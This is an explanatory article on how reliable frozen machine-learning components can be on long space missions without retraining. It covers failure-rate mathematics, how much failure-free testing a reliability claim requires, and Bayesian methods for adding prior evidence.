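# Reliability of AI systems on long missions without retraining, and their response to unforeseen conditions

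## What long missions demand of a frozen learned component

Some AI systems have to work for years on deep-space probes, under the sea or at unattended sites on land, where nobody can repair or retrain them. Such a system usually contains at least one learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A typical one, on the European Space Agency satellite Φsat-1, filtered out cloudy and low-quality pictures of the Earth before transmission (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *AI Infrastructure in Space*).

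Engineers train and test the component on the ground, then launch it. A frozen component is one whose parameters (the numbers learned in training) don't change after that. Anyone who relies on it for a long mission wants to know the probability that it will last, and what the system will do in situations that nobody anticipated when collecting the training data. Engineers estimate the probability from statistics on expected inputs, which contain almost no information about situations without examples.

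### Why engineers may be unable to retrain it

On Earth, when a network starts to make mistakes, engineers routinely collect new examples, have people label them, retrain the network and send out the update. Wang (2025) points out in *Space AI* that much AI work on Earth assumes plenty of data, access for maintenance and upgrades, fast links and frequent human oversight. A long mission can lack any of these.

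Distance is the most obvious obstacle. On 18 November 2026, NASA's Voyager 1, launched in 1977, reached a distance of one light-day from Earth. A command now takes 24 hours to arrive and the answer takes another 24 (IBTimes UK, *NASA's Voyager 1 Hits Historic One Light-Day Milestone*; Strickland, 2025, *Voyager 1 will reach one light-day from Earth in 2026*). Voyager carries no neural network, but a probe at the same distance that used one to make a decision every minute would make 2,880 decisions between reporting a problem and receiving an answer, even if the engineers replied at once. Engineers often need longer than that to reply. Four days before the milestone, NASA's team noticed that Voyager's carrier signal was arriving without any science or engineering data, and NASA says finding the cause could take weeks or longer.

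Limited bandwidth makes this worse, because a spacecraft must send the inputs its network handled badly to Earth before people can label them. The largest dishes of NASA's Deep Space Network, 70 metres across, receive Voyager's data at around 160 bits per second, and the probe's whole memory holds about 69 kilobytes, according to The Watchers' *Right about now, Voyager 1 is crossing a line* (2026). At that speed, a one-megabyte picture would take about 14 hours to receive, and a thousand pictures would take 19 months of continuous reception. Newer probes closer to Earth do far better, but they must also send their data back for labelling.

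Those labels are scarce in any case. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Space Robot Operations* that real data from space operations are rare, especially on anomalies and failures. Sometimes nobody on the ground knows the right answer either, such as how much weight a patch of unfamiliar soil will bear. The robot could in principle learn this by trying, but Huang and colleagues object that trial and error in orbit is expensive and possibly hazardous, and that spacecraft have little computing power to spare for it.

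Some machines have no working channel for an update. Seawater blocks ordinary radio, and the acoustic links that replace it carry little data. AstroForge, an asteroid-mining company, plans a 2027 mission that will take no commands from the ground after separation (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*).

Many missions are less cut off than this, so retraining is slow or rare rather than impossible. Even Voyager still gets software fixes after 49 years. In July 2026 AFRL, the research laboratory of the US Air Force, reported that it had uploaded a neural network to a small satellite already in orbit, and that the network then controlled the satellite's orientation. On another satellite, BUPT-2, a system called SateLight updates applications by uploading only the differences between the old and new versions, and it can restore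 the old version if something goes wrong. Li and colleagues report that this cut the transmission time of updates by 57% on average. Uploads still have to wait for contact windows, the periods in which a ground station can reach the satellite, and nobody can normally repair the hardware.

So "without retraining" is a matter of degree. The degree depends on how many decisions the component makes between a change in its conditions and the arrival of an update that deals with the change. The component must operate unchanged for that period, which might be a few days in Earth orbit, or the entire mission for a machine that cannot receive updates.

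### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech mixes up. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard definitions. A *failure* is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the established or supposed cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant for years before something activates them, and many errors cause no failure because they never reach the system's external state.

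A rover's network might learn to recognise rocks from pictures that were all taken around noon. Its parameters then contain a fault that makes it label long shadows as rocks, but the fault has no effect while the sun is high. On the first evening drive, a picture with long shadows activates the fault and puts an error on the rover's map, a rock that does not exist. The error leads to a failure if the rover halts in front of a clear path, but not if a laser range-finder corrects the map in time.

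The network itself failed in both versions of the story, because its output was wrong. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, describes a general chain in which an activated fault causes an error, the error propagates and causes a failure, and the failure of one part then acts as a fault in the larger system. The probability that the component gives a wrong output is therefore different from the probability that the mission is lost, and much of the system's engineering serves to keep the first from leading to the second.

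Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification did not adequately describe the system's purpose. This matters more for learned components than for ordinary programs. Engineers train a network to recognize rocks largely because nobody can fully describe what a rock looks like. The training data therefore serve as much of the specification, and gaps in the data become gaps in the specification.

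### Failure rate and mission reliability

The failure rate, or hazard, $h(t)$ is the chance of failure per unit of time at time $t$, given that the system has worked until then. Mission reliability $R(T)$ is the probability that the system works from the start of the mission to its end at time $T$. To get from $h$ to $R$, imagine a large number of identical missions. In a short interval $dt$, a share $h(t)\,dt$ of those still working will fail, so the surviving share $R$ shrinks by $h(t)R(t)\,dt$. Adding up these losses over the whole mission gives

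$$R(T) = \exp\left(-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt\right).$$

If the failure rate is a constant $\lambda$, this becomes $R(T) = e^{-\lambda T}$, and the mean time to failure is $1/\lambda$. A system with a mean time to failure of five years has only a 37% chance of lasting five years. For a 95% chance of lasting that long, the mean has to be about 97 years.

### Why a network that never changes fails at random

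A motor's failure rate rises with age because its bearings wear, but a program has no parts that wear. Butler and Finelli write in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software faults are present from the beginning, and that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. A fixed program still fails at random times because its surroundings supply a sequence of inputs that nobody can predict in detail, and some of those inputs activate a fault.

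As long as its hardware works and it uses no deliberate randomness, a frozen network always produces the same output for the same input. Training has therefore already determined which inputs it gets right and which it gets wrong. The remaining uncertainty is how often the mission will produce inputs that it gets wrong.

For this engineers need an operational profile: the probability distribution of the inputs that a system meets in use. The notion comes from software engineering, and *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) attributes it to a work of 1993 by Musa. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use it to define the failure probability per decision of a classifier. Write $\mathrm{Op}(x)$ for the profile's density at input $x$. Then

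$$p = \int \mathbf{1}\{\text{the network is wrong on } x\}\;\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for inputs that the network gets wrong and 0 for the rest. In words, $p$ is the chance that the network is wrong on one input drawn at random from those it meets in use.

$p$ therefore depends on both the network and its surroundings. Suppose a network misreads one picture in ten million when the camera lens is clean and one in a thousand when dust covers it. If the lens stays clean, $p$ is $10^{-7}$. If dust covers the lens for 1% of the pictures, the same network with the same parameters has a $p$ of about $10^{-5}$, a hundred times higher.

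A frozen component can therefore fail from three sources:

- *Faults present from the start.* Training leaves some inputs on the wrong side of the border, and the mission sooner or later supplies one of them.
- *Changed inputs.* The border stays where it was, but the profile moves, as with the dusty lens, and puts more weight on inputs that the network gets wrong.
- *Corrupted hardware.* Radiation, for example, can flip a bit in memory, after which the spacecraft runs a slightly different network from the one that engineers tested, with a border somewhere else.

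Only faults present from the start give a constant failure rate, and only while the profile does not change. Changed inputs and corrupted hardware make $p$ vary with time, so it becomes $p(t)$. If every wrong decision counts as a system failure, and the system makes $K$ decisions per unit of time, the failure rate is roughly $h(t) = K\,p(t)$. Butler and Finelli remark that this makes the analysis even harder, because testers would have to estimate a value for each point in the mission instead of a single number.

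### Expected and unexpected conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those it was trained or tested on. Designers can foresee some shifts, such as dust on a lens. They can smear a lens with dust in the laboratory, measure how often the network is wrong, guess how dusty the site will be and put both numbers into the integral above, though the guess may be poor.

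A novel condition is a kind of situation that is absent from training, testing and the designers' list of hazards. It has no measured error rate and no estimated frequency, so a mission reliability calculated before launch either omits it or covers it with a margin chosen by judgement. Reliability under expected conditions and adaptability to unexpected ones therefore need separate assessment. Reliability is a probability calculated for a profile of expected conditions. Adaptability is the capacity to keep giving useful service, or at least to reach a safe state, in conditions the profile does not cover. A system can be very reliable but barely adaptable. Huang and colleagues describe the robot arms on the outside of space stations as mature for structured tasks, yet unexpected states generally still require human intervention.

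Fault tolerance is also distinct from adaptability, though people often confuse the two. Avižienis and colleagues define it as avoiding service failures in the presence of faults. In a standard example, three computers vote on every result, so if one breaks, the other two outvote it. The system's design stays the same, and engineers planned its response before launch. Sometimes the plan is to give up part of the service, as when a spacecraft detects a fault and enters safe mode, a minimal state in which it waits. An adaptive system goes further and alters its own parameters or behaviour during the mission, for example by recalibrating its image classifier as the lens darkens. Unlike this onboard adaptation, retraining from the ground is maintenance, which Avižienis and colleagues describe as involving an external agent. They give the remote reloading of software as an example.

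Taking the majority output of three copies of a frozen network protects against memory damage in one copy, but all three will make the same error on a misleading image. A network that adapts might learn to interpret the image correctly, but each change makes it less like the network engineers tested, so the pre-launch test results become weaker evidence of how it will behave.

### A five-year mission with one decision a minute

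Suppose a probe flies for five years and its learned component makes one decision a minute, such as whether the next picture shows an obstacle. That comes to about 2.63 million decisions. The sponsors require a mission reliability of 95%. Suppose also, for now, that one failed decision ends the mission.

If $p$ is constant and the inputs are independent of one another, the chance of getting through $n$ decisions without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, which for small $p$ and large $n$ is almost exactly $e^{-np}$. Butler and Finelli use the same approximation. Setting it equal to 0.95 gives

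$$p = \frac{-\ln 0.95}{2.63 \times 10^{6}} \approx 1.95 \times 10^{-8},$$

or one wrong decision in about 51 million, which is nearly twenty times as many decisions as the mission contains.

| Failure probability per decision | Expected wrong decisions in five years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 2,630 | practically zero |
| $10^{-6}$ | 2.6 | 7% |
| $10^{-7}$ | 0.26 | 77% |
| $1.95 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.05 | 95% |

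The classifier in the top row is right 99.9% of the time. That would be an excellent score on many image tests, but here it means a mistake about every 17 hours. The requirement is mild by aviation standards, however. It corresponds to a failure rate of about $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, which Butler and Finelli class as moderate reliability. Their stricter example is a system that handles ten inputs a second and may fail with a probability of at most $10^{-9}$ in ten hours, which requires a failure probability per input of $2.78 \times 10^{-15}$.

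The assumption that any wrong decision ends the mission is too strict for most real systems, because most wrong decisions are recoverable. Dong and colleagues make the same point about safety, using traffic lights as an example. A classifier that labels a red light green endangers people, while one that labels a green light red only delays the car. If a share $q$ of wrong decisions is fatal to the mission, the limit on $p$ rises to $1.95 \times 10^{-8}/q$. With one fatal mistake in a thousand, the limit would be about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and the component could make about 50 mistakes over the five years.

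Mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. Two pictures taken a minute apart by the same camera show nearly the same scene, so a network that misreads one will probably misread the next. For a given $p$, this bunching makes a mission without any mistake somewhat more likely than the formula suggests, because the same number of mistakes falls into fewer episodes. But a spacecraft that can recover from one false obstacle may not recover from forty in a row, so the share $q$ needs evidence of its own. That share is also unlikely to stay the same throughout the flight, because a false obstacle that causes a few minutes' delay in cruise could lead to the loss of the spacecraft during a landing.

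## How much failure-free testing a mission-length claim needs

The five-year probe needs a component that makes at most one wrong decision in about 51 million. Engineers cannot determine the component's error rate from the network's parameters, so the direct way to show that it meets this requirement is to run it on many inputs drawn from the operational profile and count the failures. The best possible result is no failures, and the required length of the test depends on how unlikely that result must be for a component that is too unreliable.

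### From a clean test to a claim

The chance of $n$ independent decisions without a failure is $(1-p)^n$, as before, so the probability of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

The approximation works because $(1-p)^n$ equals $e^{n\ln(1-p)}$, and $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$ when $p$ is small.

Now let $p_0$ be the largest acceptable failure probability. A component at that limit passes $n$ tests without a failure with probability $(1-p_0)^n$, and any worse component passes less often. A tester who wants an unacceptable component to slip through with probability at most $a$ therefore needs $(1-p_0)^n \le a$, or

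$$n \ge \frac{\ln a}{\ln(1-p_0)} \approx \frac{-\ln a}{p_0}.$$

Statisticians call $1-a$ the confidence. The numerator is 3.00 at 95% confidence and 4.61 at 99%. The 95% value gives the "rule of three", which is that claiming $p_0$ requires $3/p_0$ tests without a failure. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) applies the same bound to a network that detects objects with a laser scanner, and points out that the bound is a minimum, since any failure raises the number of tests required.

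A clean result at 95% confidence means that a component at or beyond the limit would pass the test without a failure at most one time in twenty. This is not the same as a 95% probability that the tested component is good enough.

### Fifty-nine missions without a failure

For the probe, $p_0$ is $1.95\times10^{-8}$, and 95% confidence requires about 154 million failure-free decisions. Testing would take 292 years at one decision a minute, or about 43 hours in a simulator running 1,000 decisions a second.

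The same result is easier to see in whole missions. A component with mission reliability $R$ survives $m$ independent missions with probability $R^m$, so keeping that probability at or below $a$ requires $m \ge \ln a/\ln R$. With $R=0.95$ and $a=0.05$, the bound is 58.4, so the tester needs 59 complete missions, however many decisions each mission contains.

| Mission reliability to claim | Clean missions at 95% confidence | Clean missions at 99% confidence |
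|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 90% | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

One failure-free rehearsal of a five-year mission supports a claim of only 5% mission reliability at 95% confidence, because a component with 5% reliability would still complete one mission in twenty.

The test can also easily reject a system that meets the requirement. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers a system whose true failure probability is about half the permitted one. Such a system would complete the 59 missions without a failure only about 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system would need a mission reliability of about 99.9%, well above the 95% being demonstrated.

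### What one failure costs

Suppose the simulated probe misreads a single picture. If the engineers leave the component as it is, they can still make the claim, but they need a longer test. With $np_0$ failures expected at the limit, the probability of seeing none or one is $e^{-np_0}(1+np_0)$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $np_0=4.74$ instead of 3.00, so the test grows from 59 missions to 93, or 243 million decisions. A second failure raises it to 123 missions. The general formula for $k$ failures, which Owens and de Weck (2019), in *How Much Testing is Needed to Manage Supportability Risks for Beyond-LEO Missions?*, use for spacecraft hardware, is

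$$n p_0 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\chi^2_{0.95}(2k+2),$$

where the right-hand side contains the 95th percentile of the chi-square distribution with $2k+2$ degrees of freedom.

The tester has to choose the rule before the test starts. If the tester plans 59 missions and extends the test to 93 only after seeing a failure, a bad component's probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

Most engineers would rather repair the fault. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, recommends treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free operation since the repair, because a bad repair can do unlimited damage. Repairing a network usually means retraining it, which can change its output on any input, including those it used to get right, so the count of failure-free missions restarts at zero.

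### Butler and Finelli's million years

The probe's 43 hours look manageable because its requirement is mild. Butler and Finelli give a stricter example, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ in ten hours. The mean time to failure is then about $10^{10}$ hours, so a single copy on test would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With ten copies, the first failure would take 114,000 years on average, and with ten thousand copies, 114 years. Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such systems.

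Waiting for one failure is not enough to tell a good system from a bad one. In their appendix, they try to distinguish a mean time to failure of $10^{10}$ hours from one of $10^9$, with a 5% risk of rejecting the better system and a 1% risk of accepting the worse. That requires waiting for three failures, which makes the test three times as long.

They also work out what faster testing would gain. If one test takes $r$ seconds, the expected time to the first failure is $r/p$. A system with $K$ inputs per unit of time and a permitted failure probability $P$ over a mission of length $t$ needs $p\approx P/(Kt)$, so the expected test time is $rKt/P$. For the same ten-hour requirement and a tenth of a second per test, they get:

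| Inputs to the system | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

The probe also makes one decision a minute, but its requirement permits a failure probability per decision about 12,000 times higher. At a tenth of a second per test, the expected time to a first failure would therefore be 59 days rather than 1,900 years.

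Butler and Finelli consider their table optimistic. Slow systems usually do more computing per input, so $r$ tends to grow as $K$ falls. The test time must also include checking whether each answer is right.

All of this assumes a constant $p$. If $p$ varies, the tester would have to test the system at each moment of interest, starting from a random state it could be in at that moment. For the probe, a separate demonstration for each of its 60 months would take 9.2 billion decisions, or 107 days at 1,000 a second. Simulating complete missions avoids repeating the demonstration for each month, since each simulated mission covers all 60, but the simulator then has to age the lens and sensors as the real flight would.

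### Littlewood and Strigini's argument from ignorance

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treat the unknown failure rate $\lambda$ as something to hold beliefs about. Take an observer with no idea of $\lambda$, who considers all values equally plausible. After a failure-free time $t_0$, each value gets the weight $e^{-\lambda t_0}$, the probability that such a system would have survived so long. Averaging the chance of surviving a further time $t$ over these weights gives

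$$P(\text{no failure for a further } t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, this observer gives the system an even chance of lasting another 1,000. The observer must see $10^9$ failure-free hours before expecting a median of $10^9$ hours to the next failure.

For the probe, a 95% chance of surviving the next mission requires $t_0 = 19t$, or 19 failure-free missions instead of 59. The counts differ because the 19 missions give a single probability of success, averaged over the uncertainty about $\lambda$, while the 59 missions limit how often a component with a true reliability below 95% would pass. Littlewood and Strigini expect the two approaches to agree within an order of magnitude in general, unless the observer starts with strong beliefs. In one of their examples, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but tests for only a thousand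 must almost believe in the million hours before testing, so nearly all the support has to come from prior evidence.

### Counting on repairs to raise reliability

Developers usually test a program until it fails, repair it and resume testing, rather than wait for a failure-free run. The lengthening gaps between failures suggest how reliable the latest version is. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to those gaps and extrapolates it.

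Butler and Finelli try this on six programs from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 at the first recorded stage to 0.00077 after six bugs were removed. A straight line fits the logarithms of the probabilities reasonably well. Extending that line to the $2.78\times10^{-15}$ per input of the strict example, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Butler and Finelli repeat the exercise for a system that receives one input a minute, has a failure limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour and is tested a thousand times faster than real time. Finding the last bug would still take between 19 and 66 years.

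The same line looks much more attractive at the probe's milder level, where it reaches $1.95\times10^{-8}$ after 12 bugs. Finding the twelfth takes about 19 million tests, or five hours at 1,000 a second, which is far less than the 154 million failure-free decisions the direct test needs. But this estimate assumes that a line fitted to six points continues over another four orders of magnitude, and that every repair works.

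Both assumptions are doubtful. Littlewood and Strigini report on a command and control system for which a growth model estimated a mean time to failure of 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing. By the 130th failure, the estimate had risen to 1,054 seconds, but testing had reached 74,364 seconds, so the ratio of test time to estimated mean time to failure had risen from 22 to 70. They explain that faults that cause frequent failures show up early, while the remaining faults are harder to find and removing them improves reliability less. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. As for repairs, Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain high confidence in the last one without a long failure-free run afterwards, which is the testing the growth model was meant to shorten.

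### Whether fast simulation removes the problem

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, draws on work at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory to argue that computers are now fast enough to make very long tests practical. His team ran 320 test cases a second on each processor core, using a control algorithm already in service. At that speed, a 32-core machine would finish the probe's 154 million decisions in a little over four hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulation has made very long tests feasible. They reject the fixed numerical limits that others had read into their earlier work, because what testers can demonstrate depends on the system and the budget. They argue that, with the quantity of testing less of an obstacle, the doubt is now whether the test set-up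 and its judgements of right and wrong can be trusted.

The probe's reliability claim depends heavily on whether the simulator draws from the true operational profile. Suppose 59 clean simulated missions support a reliability of 95%, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the real mission brings a condition the simulator cannot produce. If the component fails in that condition, the supported reliability drops to 85.5%, and more simulation of the same kind would not raise it. To keep the 95% claim, the engineers would need separate grounds for believing that such conditions are very unlikely or harmless.

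Testing known conditions in the wrong proportions is easier to correct. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes sorting the test cases into classes, comparing each class's share of the tests with its modelled probability in use, and re-weighting the results. This still requires knowing those probabilities. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) makes a related distinction between tests used to find failures and tests used to support acceptance of a product. Benchmarks of deliberately hard tasks are the first kind, so their scores are not estimates of $p$.

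Software can shut down the reactor at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, and its developers originally needed to claim that it would fail at most once in 10,000 demands. According to Littlewood, the tests available as evidence for licensing were intensive but not statistically representative of real demands, and experts agreed only on a claim of one failure in 1,000. Engineers later ran a statistical test of about 46,000 demands, roughly the number required to support the one-in-10,000 claim at 99% confidence.

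Proof can reduce the amount of sampling. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that limiting the failure probability to $10^{-9}$ by sampling alone takes three billion failure-free runs. If engineers have proved the program correct on all but a share $w$ of its inputs, failures can only come from that share, so the number of tests needed is multiplied by $w$. A proof covering 99% of the probe's operational profile would leave about 1.5 million decisions to sample. But $w$ is calculated from that profile, so an error in the profile carries over into $w$.

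The simulator also has to reproduce the order of events. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject the assumption that a program has the same chance of success every time it runs. They point out that a million separate one-hour runs give no assurance that the program will run for two hours. One of their examples is a program with a 16-bit counter that works 65,535 times and fails the next time, when the counter wraps round to zero. On a probe that counts its decisions this way, the failure would come after 45 days. The clocks, buffers and filters around a frozen image classifier have memory, though the classifier itself may not.

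This is a good objection to adding up short tests, but a weaker one to statistics in general. If each test is a complete simulated mission, with its clock and memory running throughout, the counter overflows in every test and the tester sees it. Treating the mission as the unit also handles mistakes that come in bunches, because the calculation of 59 only requires the missions to be independent of one another, not the mistakes within a mission. The missions can also run in parallel, and 59 machines making 1,000 decisions a second would each finish one in 44 minutes.

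Test missions are hard to make independent. If all 59 use the same terrain model and the same assumptions about dust, they test only one case of each. Testers who count individual decisions instead of missions have to account explicitly for the dependence between decisions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2023) does this with two unknowns, the failure probability and the chance that an execution fails when the previous one did.

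Finally, testing needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether each answer is right. In Ashmore's set-up the oracle was an executable formal specification, and it took up most of the testing time. The software alone ran about a million cases a second per core. A network that recognises rocks has no such specification. People could label the pictures instead, but labelling 154 million pictures at five seconds each would take one person about 107 working years, and human labellers make mistakes far more often than once in 51 million.

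A simulator avoids the labelling because it records where it placed the rock, but the results apply to real pictures only to the extent that the simulated ones resemble them. If the oracle wrongly reports a failure once in a million cases, the engineers will have about 154 false alarms to investigate. If it makes the same mistakes as the network, the test will count those mistakes as correct answers, however often they occur.

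### How NASA estimates hardware failure rates

NASA faces a similar problem in estimating how often the pumps, valves and filters that keep astronauts alive will fail. Owens and de Weck describe how the agency uses operating experience from the International Space Station to estimate failure rates for missions beyond low Earth orbit, where crews cannot count on resupply. The same statistics apply, so showing a given mean time between failures with 95% confidence requires a unit to run for three times that long without failing.

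The evidence is better in several ways, however. The station's equipment works in orbit under real loads, so engineers don't have to guess most of the operational profile, and a stopped pump is easy to recognize as a failure. The crew can replace a failed unit, so each failure adds to the data without ending the mission. NASA also needs the failure rates mainly to decide how many spares to carry, and even a rough estimate is useful for that. For a hypothetical 1,200-day Mars mission, Owens and de Weck find that station experience up to 2019 cut the required mass of life-support spares by more than a quarter.

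The station's original failure-rate estimates were often wrong, and experience raised about 15% of them. A pump assembly in the urine processor first failed after only 12% of its predicted mean time between failures. Estimates can remain uncertain even after long observation. In a simulated example with five years of operation and five failures, the 80% confidence interval extends about a factor of two on either side of the true rate.

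Hardware testers can save time by running several units at once, because each unit fails at its own random moment. Thirty units that each run for a tenth of the target time give 95% confidence about random failures, although Owens and de Weck warn that such a test would miss parts that wear out later. A frozen network does not wear out, but testing extra copies helps only if they see different inputs. A flight record comparable to the simulated test would take 59 probes flying for five years, all running the same frozen network in different conditions, with no fatal mistakes.

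## Adding prior evidence and experience from other environments

Flying 59 probes to approve the sixtieth is impractical. Engineers usually know how they built a component and how similar ones have behaved elsewhere, and counting that knowledge as evidence can shorten the test. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) argue for this in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, because showing that self-driving cars have a very low accident rate by road tests alone would take an infeasible number of miles. They expect a large gain only if the car's design justifies strong expectations of safety before the road tests begin.

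The usual tool is Bayes' theorem. The assessor writes down a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of $p$ before the tests, and updates it with the test results to get a posterior.

### How an ordinary prior adds optimism

A complete prior assigns a probability to every possible range of $p$, and no assessor has evidence for all of those numbers. In practice, people pick a convenient curve and adjust it to fit the few things they know. The rest of the curve has no evidence behind it but can determine the result.

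Suppose the probe's engineers are 90% confident that $p$ is at most $10^{-9}$. They have no opinion about the other 10%, so they spread it evenly between $10^{-9}$ and 1. This puts nearly all of that 10% on high failure rates, which a few tests would expose, so the even spread is less neutral than it looks. By Bayes' theorem, after only two correct decisions the engineers would be 96% confident that the component meets the target of $1.95\times10^{-8}$.

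Less extreme choices of prior matter too. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) compares three priors from the same family of curves, all with an average $p$ of $10^{-4}$. Before any test, the confidence that $p$ is at most $10^{-4}$ is 60%, 63% or 83%, depending on the prior.

### Using the worst prior that fits

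In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states a few beliefs instead of choosing a full prior distribution, considers every prior compatible with those beliefs, and reports the lowest posterior confidence that any of these priors produces. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) presents this as a way to keep the rigour of Bayesian methods while reducing the risk of accidental misuse.

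In the simplest case, the assessor starts with one belief about $p$, the component's probability of failure on each decision. The assessor has confidence $t$ that $p$ is at most $e$, and wants to claim that $p$ is at most $b$, where $b$ is larger than $e$. The component then makes $n$ independent decisions without a failure, which has probability $(1-p)^n$.

To find the worst prior, consider where a pessimist could put the probability:

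- The share $t$ has to lie between 0 and $e$. The pessimist puts all of it at $e$, where a good component is least likely to have passed the tests, so the clean result supports it as little as possible.
- The share $1-t$ lies above $e$. Anything between $e$ and $b$ would count in favour of the claim, and a component far above $b$ would probably have failed a test. The pessimist therefore puts all of it just above $b$, where the component misses the target but is as likely as possible to pass.

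Bayes' theorem weights each share by its chance of passing, so the worst-case confidence in the target is

$$C=\frac{t(1-e)^n}{t(1-e)^n+(1-t)(1-b)^n}.$$

Dividing the confidence by the remaining doubt makes the effect of testing easier to see:

$$\frac{C}{1-C}\approx\frac{t}{1-t}\,\exp\big(n(b-e)\big).$$

The assessor starts with odds of $t$ to $1-t$, and each clean decision multiplies them by the same small factor.

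For the probe, let $t=0.9$, $e=10^{-9}$ and $b=1.95\times10^{-8}$. The odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, so

$$n=\frac{\ln(19/9)}{1.85\times10^{-8}}\approx4.0\times10^{7}.$$

This is about a quarter of the 154 million decisions the direct test requires. A simulator running 1,000 decisions a second would finish this test in about 11 hours. Unlike the direct test's 95%, this figure is the probability that the component meets the target, given the engineers' prior belief.

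### What could justify 90% confidence in a network

The saving depends almost entirely on $t$. With the same $e$ and $b$, the test lengths are:

| Confidence beforehand that $p\le10^{-9}$ | Failure-free decisions for 95% confidence | Equivalent in five-year missions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | none | 0 |
| 90% | 40 million | 15 |
| 75% | 100 million | 38 |
| 50% | 159 million | 61 |
| 25% | 219 million | 83 |
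| 10% | 278 million | 106 |

Below about 53%, the engineers would need a longer test than if they had ignored their prior evidence. In the top row they need no test, because they already believe the claim it would support.

The prior belief also has to concern failure probabilities below the target. A run of 30,000 labelled pictures without a failure could support a claim that $p$ is at most $10^{-4}$. But 90% confidence in that claim would not help here, because a pessimistic prior could put the whole 90% just above the target of $1.95\times10^{-8}$, and the worst-case confidence would then stay at zero however long the test ran.

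The track record of similar networks is a difficult source for $t$. A value of 90% would be reasonable if nine out of ten networks from the same team had turned out to be as good as $10^{-9}$, but showing this for a single network takes three billion failure-free decisions, about twenty times as many as the direct test for the probe. If the engineers are confident because the network did well in the simulator, those runs are already included in $t$ and they can't count them again.

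For ordinary software, other kinds of evidence include successful operation in other environments, detailed analysis of blocks of code, and the quality of the development process (Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*). Neural networks are harder to analyse, because engineers struggle to specify what a network must do, trace a wrong output to its cause, or review the network's internals exhaustively (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020, *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*). *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes taking partial prior knowledge from development activities and from verification techniques made for networks, and lists open challenges. None of this gives an obvious route to 90% confidence that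 a network makes no more than one mistake per billion decisions. The lower half of the table, where the prior saves nothing, seems more realistic for a network that recognises rocks.

### When the tests may be correlated

The formula assumes independent tests. Salako and Zhao's model allows for doubt about this through $\lambda$, the probability that one failure is followed by another. The tests are independent if $\lambda$ equals $p$, while failures and successes both cluster if $\lambda$ is larger. If $\lambda=1$, every test has the same outcome as the first. A component with failure probability $b$ would then pass any number of tests with probability $1-b$, which is close to 1 for the probe.

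This extreme case represents some ordinary testing problems. Salako and Zhao mention tests that happen to be too easy, a generator that never produces the inputs a program gets wrong, and an oracle that misses failures. In each case, the tests keep showing no failures even though the component is not good enough.

Suppose the probe's engineers keep $t=0.9$ but allow a 1% chance that their tests are positively correlated. The worst prior puts that 1% on a component just above the target with $\lambda=1$. Reaching 95% confidence then takes 48 million decisions instead of 40 million. Confidence peaks at 98.5% after about 260 million failure-free decisions, then falls to 95% after 1.6 billion and 50% after 4.5 billion. By then even a component with $p=10^{-9}$ would probably have failed a few times, so a faulty test set-up has become the better explanation for the perfect record. If the initial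 doubt is 5%, confidence never exceeds about 94%, so no amount of testing can support the claim at the 95% level.

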